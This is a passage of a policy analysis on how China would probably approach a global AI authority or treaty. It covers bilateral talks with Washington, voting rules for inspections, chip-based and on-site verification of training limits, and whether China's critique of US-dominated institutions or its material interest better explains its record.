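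Chinese officials reconcile bilateral talks with their support for the UN mainly by reserving the talks for exchanging views and preventing accidents, and leaving rules for everyone to the UN. Xi also presents stable relations between China and the United States as a benefit to other countries. Yuyuan Tantian's writer adds that the talks should let more countries be heard, because all of society would bear the consequences of a failure, but does not explain how this would work when no third country takes part.

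This division works as long as the two governments only exchange warnings, because a phone line between Beijing and Washington takes nothing away from Kenya or Brazil. But if the two agreed on a definition of major risk and then brought it to the UN as a finished text, other governments could repeat Beijing's complaint about the 1963 test ban. China could avoid that complaint by bringing an unfinished draft, but agreement would then take longer and the United States might lose interest.

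Bilateral talks can also be defended on practical grounds, because the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI and a government that wants any American commitment has to seek it directly. Beijing's choice of negotiators suggests that it sees the talks this way, since the diplomats who defend equality at the UN are apparently not in charge of them. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and at what level, Mao told him to ask the "competent department", according to Wallstreetcn.

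### Real limits, or relief from controls?

An optimist would say that Beijing is beginning to treat loss of control as a separate issue, on which it would accept real limits even while the dispute over chips continues. The domestic measures support this view, because China adopted them without any American concession. In November 2026, Xi also called for closer coordination on AI safety even though Washington tightened chip controls in the week of the summit. By contrast, in July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear arms-control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

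Sceptics see the safety talks as a way to win relief from export controls. They can point out that He Lifeng's team discussed AI alongside tariffs, under a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. A negotiator handling both subjects can easily offer progress on one in return for movement on the other. Qing's essay partly blames export controls for the difficulty of joint risk assessment. A negotiator could use this to argue that the controls erode the trust that safety work needs, and that lifting them would therefore improve safety.

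The trade setting is weaker evidence than it looks that Beijing only wants relief from chip controls, because Washington also chose to send its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. China has not seemed desperate for American chips either. Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy with a licence, and attributed it to China's effort to build its own. Beijing might still want better chips, or the freedom to buy chipmaking machines. But so far it has talked about safety without receiving any relief, which is hard to explain if relief were its only aim.

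The same suspicion applies to the American side. When Bessent announced the military understanding in an interview, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington uses safety to justify staying ahead.

Beijing probably fears losing control of AI and also wants concessions in return for cooperating, much as it wanted a test-ban treaty but bargained over its terms until the last month of negotiations. The fear has made Chinese officials more willing to talk to Washington and to discuss a duty to report accidents, but has not yet led them to accept limits on AI training or foreign inspections. A reporting rule would be an easy early test of how far this fear outweighs China's grievance over US dominance. China could adopt one while the chip controls remained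 in force, and complying would require it to admit its own failures.

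## Which terms Beijing would probably accept, bargain over or refuse

The Chinese government has not published conditions for joining a global AI authority, so the positions in the table below are inferences, based mainly on what China has signed, ratified or refused elsewhere and secondarily on what its officials have said. Confidence is high where China's conduct and recent official texts agree, medium where they conflict or the precedent is only partly comparable, and low where the evidence is mostly analogy.

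| Term | Likely position | Main precedent | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the UN | Ask for one, but trade it for a founder's role | WAICO, which China placed outside the UN | High on the request, medium on the trade |
| Voting rule | Accept one vote per state, with large majorities for sensitive decisions | WAICO's Council; the test-ban talks | High |
| Permanent seats | Accept them if China has one, refuse them otherwise | Security Council; China's veto at the AIIB | Medium |
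| Budget | Accept a large share | China's UN dues | High |
| Headquarters and staffing | Bargain, mainly for senior posts | Standards committees; UN agencies | Medium |
| Scope | Civilian AI only | WAICO; closed nuclear sites | High |
| Inspection | Bargain over evidence, votes and access | Chemical weapons and test-ban treaties | Medium on the demands, low on the outcome |
| Chips and export controls | Refuse a system that supplier states run, and ask for relief | Supplier regimes; US chip rules | High |
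| Access to technology | Ask for a right, settle for a promise | The 2024 UN resolution | High |
| Dispute settlement | Accept rulings on trade and technical tests, refuse them on security and censorship | WTO cases; the South China Sea award | Medium |
| Penalties | Accept those it could block, refuse automatic ones | Chemical weapons treaty; Security Council veto | Medium |

### Money, seats and scope

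Beijing could most easily make concessions on funding. In a white paper, China's State Council Information Office reports that China's share of the UN's regular budget rose from less than 1 percent in 2000 to over 20 percent in 2025, and an AI agency would probably cost far less than the UN. It also counts an IMF centre in Shanghai and a growing share of Chinese staff at UN agencies among the country's achievements, so Chinese negotiators would probably ask for a regional office and some senior posts. They could accept a headquarters outside China, since China already belongs to the nuclear agency in Vienna and the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague.

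China has emphasised the UN more in its arguments than in its conduct. The white paper urges countries to uphold the UN-centred system "instead of reinventing the wheel", but a month later China founded WAICO outside the UN. Beijing would probably first ask for a UN agency, then settle for a body that reports to the General Assembly, as long as China had helped write the founding text.

Chinese diplomats are unlikely to propose permanent seats on an AI board, because many developing countries would object. They could seek the same advantage less openly by proposing selection criteria that favour large powers, like those the test-ban treaty uses to choose its council members. If the criteria were computing power and technical staff, China would in practice always have a seat.

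The evidence suggests that Beijing would probably refuse to let a global authority cover military AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a largely Chinese-written report, leaves out military uses even though it calls them an important part of the subject. Excluding them from any authority's remit would create an obvious gap, because a government could move a forbidden training run into a military data centre.

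Penalties would be harder to agree on than rulings. China accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members may recommend collective measures and refer grave cases to the UN, where China has a Security Council veto. It would probably accept the same arrangement for AI, but it could not veto an automatic penalty, such as an end to chip deliveries once inspectors reported a breach.

### Twenty votes out of thirty-five

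The share of votes needed to start an inspection could decide whether the right to inspect is worth anything. Suppose an authority has a board of 35 states, the size of the IAEA's, and all of them vote on whether to inspect a Chinese data centre. Twenty vote in favour and 15, including China, vote against.

| Rule | Votes needed | Result | Votes that would prevent the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
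| Simple majority | 18 to approve | Goes ahead | 18 |
| Test-ban proportion (30 of 51) | 21 to approve | Fails | 15 |
| Two thirds | 24 to approve | Fails | 12 |
| Chemical-weapons rule (three quarters) | 27 to stop it | Goes ahead | 27 |

The request fails by one vote under the test-ban proportion. To block it, China would need 14 allies under that rule, 11 under a two-thirds rule, and 26 under the chemical-weapons rule. China would probably ask for a two-thirds approval threshold and settle near the test-ban figure. It might accept the chemical-weapons rule if the same limits bound the United States and staying out carried a real commercial cost, as was true for chemicals.

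China may have softened its position on evidence without announcing it. In 1996 its negotiators objected to intelligence from national satellites because only a few states had good ones. China now has a large satellite fleet, and big data centres are easy to see from above because they give off so much heat. Chinese officials could still object to secret human sources, and the *Yinhe* incident would strengthen their case.

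### Chips that report, or inspectors who visit

Rivals will not limit themselves if they cannot check on each other, because one-sided restraint could leave a state at a strategic disadvantage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore sets out six layers of checks and examines how to combine them to cover each other's weak points. The most convenient checks would use the chips themselves, which could count their own calculations or produce a cryptographic proof that a training run had stayed within the rules. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals depend on such tools, but none yet works well enough for a treaty.

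Until verification technology is ready, inspectors will have to visit data centres in person. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such inspections can often stand in for missing technology. The choice between inspectors and monitoring devices is awkward for Beijing. It has tried to slow down inspections more often than other kinds of check, and its regulators suspected that Nvidia's H20 chips contained monitoring devices.

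The World Internet Conference's report suggests that some Chinese experts would consider both. Zeng Yi, who signed the 2024 Venice statement on AI safety, co-led the work with a Renmin University researcher and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, and staff from Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu contributed. The report describes three levels of verification. Reviewers would check a company's records against its safety commitments, testers would examine how its models behave, and engineers would "explore" technical methods, including hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what it is and what software it is running. Although the report does not represent any government's position or specify whether foreigners would do the checking, it is useful evidence that hardware checks are not taboo in China.

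### A UN agency for assessment and capacity-building

The UN's expert advisory body proposed most of the parts of such an agency in its 2024 final report: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a training network, a fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the Secretariat. The panel and the dialogue now exist. The World Internet Conference would add joint testing of models, a common form for reporting incidents, named contacts for emergencies and cross-border exercises. In its assessment of 24 countries, only about a quarter had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

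Beijing would very likely accept nearly all of this, because it has already voted for much of it. A French government commission went further in 2024, calling for a World AI Organization with binding standards and audits, and for a "1% AI" mechanism to fund computing in poorer countries. Chinese diplomats would like the funding mechanism but would ask who would carry out the audits.

Verification in this design is mostly voluntary, so the agency could warn of a dangerous training run but not stop one. Washington is also more likely than Beijing to hold out, since it voted against appointing the members of the scientific panel.

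### An inspectorate for large training runs

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge proposes an International AI Agency that would start from national rules. Developers would notify their own government before any training run above a threshold (Belfield uses 10²⁶ calculations) and submit a risk assessment. The agency would base common safeguards on the best national practices and monitor whether companies and data centres followed them. Like the IAEA, it would also be responsible for spreading the technology's benefits.

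The checks would become more intrusive in stages. Staff would first compare companies' published policies with the rules and with independent tests. They might then send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responded late might be busy with an undeclared training run, but staff would learn nothing about the work it was doing. Audits of data centres would come last, partly to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

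The slow start and the promise of shared benefits suit China's stated preferences, but the agency's origin does not. The agency would grow out of the international network of AI safety institutes, which the United States, the EU and nine other governments, most of them American allies, agreed to form without China. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a version by Robinson that avoids this problem. In that version, the UN would convene the agency, and the United States and China would begin negotiating at once so that it could open by 2028.

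Beijing would probably bargain seriously over a UN-convened inspectorate and ask for an aviation-style system, in which the agency audits national regulators and they inspect companies. This is only a medium-confidence judgement, because no Chinese official has said whether foreign inspectors could enter a data centre.

### A club that controls the chips

Belfield would back up the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement that builds on present export controls. A state without a certified system for regulating advanced AI could not import the best chips. Each chip would have an ID number in a registry, owners would record every transfer, and auditors would check random samples. Later chips would carry monitoring features. Belfield also proposes an allied training project, which would leave agreements with adversaries to its last phase.

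Beijing would very likely refuse to enter this arrangement as an applicant. The arrangement combines features that Chinese writers have attacked since the 1950s: a supplier group, a list of approved buyers and a lead for the founders. But the rule is neutral on paper, and if China's regulation were certified, it could import chips that it cannot legally buy today. China applied to join the missile regime after years outside it, so its objection to supplier clubs weakens when it has a chance of becoming a member. Beijing might help found a chip club if Chinese manufacturers became important exporters and it had a vote on who received certificates.

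### A treaty between two powers, later open to others

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer the most detailed of these designs, with a full draft treaty. They work at MIRI, which campaigns against superintelligence. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, pays for the organization and can veto its technical staff. The main limits would be as follows:

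- Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. This is below what developers had already reached in 2025, since DeepSeek's R1 used about four times as much.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, both physically present at the site.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

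The third limit supports the first. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so even at full speed they would take two years to reach the ceiling. By comparison, the American remote-access rule of November 2026 applies from about 760 H100s.

Inspectors would watch monitored sites continuously, using cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work. More sensitive sites could rely on automated checks and admit fewer foreigners, which might make military data centres easier to discuss. Surprise inspections of other sites would need the council's consensus. The country would then have 24 hours to open the site. The inspectors would need its approval, and it could face at most 20 surprise inspections a year.

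Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the chemical weapons treaty, which gives the accused state no vote, but their voting rule would let China or the United States veto an inspection of its own territory. Beijing would have good reason to like this rule. It would probably also like the council but have trouble defending it, because the two members could together amend the treaty for everyone. That would give Kenya or Brazil less influence than they have at the IMF.

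Beijing would almost certainly refuse several other clauses:

- **Protective actions.** As a last resort, one member could sabotage or bomb facilities on "credible evidence" of a forbidden project, and the others would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards. After the *Yinhe*, few Chinese leaders would trust another government's evidence that far.
- **Research.** Members would restrict work on faster AI chips and better ways to make them. Chinese chipmakers, which are still behind, would have to stop there.
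- **People.** American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organizations, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.
- **Leaving.** A state would give a year's notice and remove or disable its large AI clusters before it left.

The research clause would also be hard to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can advance the field, so inspectors could monitor the computing power and the people. But it also predicts that AI will automate much of the research, and interviews with researchers would then reveal less.

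Taiwan makes most of the chips, so the treaty could not work without it. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA. Taiwan belongs to neither the agency nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States. Beijing has tolerated this arrangement for decades and would probably accept a similar one if nothing in the text treated Taiwan as a state.

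### Limits in return for access

The designs with real limits all lead towards the same exchange. China and the United States would both declare their largest training runs, respect a common ceiling and let outsiders check compliance, and the United States would also ease its export controls for chips in monitored data centres. Under the draft treaty, AI chip sales between members would carry a presumption of approval, while non-members could expect a refusal.

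The two governments made this trade on a small scale in late 2022, when Beijing began arranging for American officials to check Chinese buyers and Washington eased restrictions on some of those buyers.

Offering chips alone may no longer be enough, given how few H200s Chinese companies have ordered. China has a greater need for the machines that make chips, and Scher and colleagues are stricter about those, because a factory keeps producing for years after a country leaves the treaty. Chinese negotiators would probably reject an agreement that let China buy chips but not the machines to make them.

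Beijing might accept limits on AI more readily if they had an end date. China long complained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained newcomers while setting the nuclear powers no deadline to disarm. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends limits that run for a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for relaxing them. A state could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a large AI data centre. The draft treaty makes leaving much harder. But whoever controlled the new organization would decide when the limits ended, so states would argue over votes and seats there too.

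Washington has strong reasons to refuse the exchange. Finke estimates the American lead at about seven months, and a low common ceiling would erase much of it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this as a drawback of their proposed treaty. American companies that accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models would also have to let an international body with Chinese inspectors see their training code and data. And the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, although its talk of joint rules with China suggests it is more open to a bilateral treaty.

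The exchange is also hard to reverse. China could expel inspectors and keep the chips it had bought. The United States could restore its controls in a day, as it did with the H20, but could not hand back what its inspectors had learned. Each government would therefore want the other to move first. To get around this, Washington could issue short-term licences for chips at particular sites and renew them as long as inspections continued. China would then have to trust the next American president, and the Senate's rejection of the test-ban treaty is a discouraging precedent.

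### Does the critique drive policy or justify it?

Many scholars of international relations would distrust any forecast that relies on the Chinese critique. They think states decide whether to join institutions based on their interests and relative power. On this view, talk of hegemony and sovereign equality is only how Chinese officials describe a calculation that any rising power would make.

Much of the record does not show whether doctrine or advantage explains China's behaviour, because both predict the same actions. WAICO, for example, suited China's doctrine and required it to give up little. Cases in which doctrine and advantage favoured different actions are more revealing.

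| Case | What the critique would predict | What material interest would predict | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968–1992 | Refuse an unequal treaty | Take the privileged rank | Refused for 24 years, then joined |
| WTO entry, 2001 | Refuse discriminatory terms | Accept them for market access | Accepted |
| Missile regime, 2004 | Denounce a closed club | Apply | Applied |
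| South China Sea award, 2016 | Respect a tribunal under a UN treaty | Reject the loss | Rejected it |
| Nvidia's H20 chip, 2025 | Avoid dependence on a rival | Buy the computing power | Discouraged purchases |

Self-interest better explains the three middle cases. The nuclear case is the best evidence for the critique, because Beijing turned down the status the treaty offered it. But that status was of little use to an isolated government that still wanted to test bombs and did not have to justify itself to anyone, and China joined once its circumstances changed. The H20 case is ambiguous, because avoiding dependence on a rival is also an interest, and regulators may also have wanted to create customers for Chinese chips.

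The critique better explains which clauses China fights over once it has decided to negotiate. In the test-ban talks, for example, China asked for satellites run under the treaty. Its complaints describe fears of secret evidence, a hostile majority and suppliers who can cut it off, and those fears also apply to AI. Repeating the critique has also made some deals harder for Beijing to justify. It would have to explain a two-member council to the developing countries it has courted with talk of equality. It could probably manage that, as it did when it took up its privileges under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

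A cleaner test would be to offer China two deals with identical limits, inspections and access to chips, one from a UN conference and the other from a group of American allies that would give it an equal vote. If China accepted only the UN's offer, that would show that its critique of US-dominated institutions affects its decisions. If it accepted either, or bargained only over the chips, the sceptics would be right to doubt that. Judging by its record so far, China would probably prefer the UN's offer but accept the other if it were the only one.

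### If China catches up

Because China is now behind the United States in AI, it wants relief from controls, no freeze at present levels and an easy way to withdraw. If its AI companies caught up with the American ones and its factories could supply them, relief would be worth less to Beijing, and inspections would be harder to accept because Chinese laboratories would have more to hide. Washington would lose its strongest leverage, so it may be able to trade access for limits only for a few years.

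Mutual limits would still be possible. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement on long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers. If the American government no longer expected to stay ahead, it would have less to lose from equal limits, and the Chinese government could sign without accepting second place.

If China led in AI, it would probably also become more supportive of barriers to entry. It has kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 2026 its officials discussed restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models. Beijing could come to accept licences for large training runs, reserved seats for the main AI powers and rules on who may buy advanced chips. India or Brazil might then oppose these terms in much the same language that China used in the 1960s.
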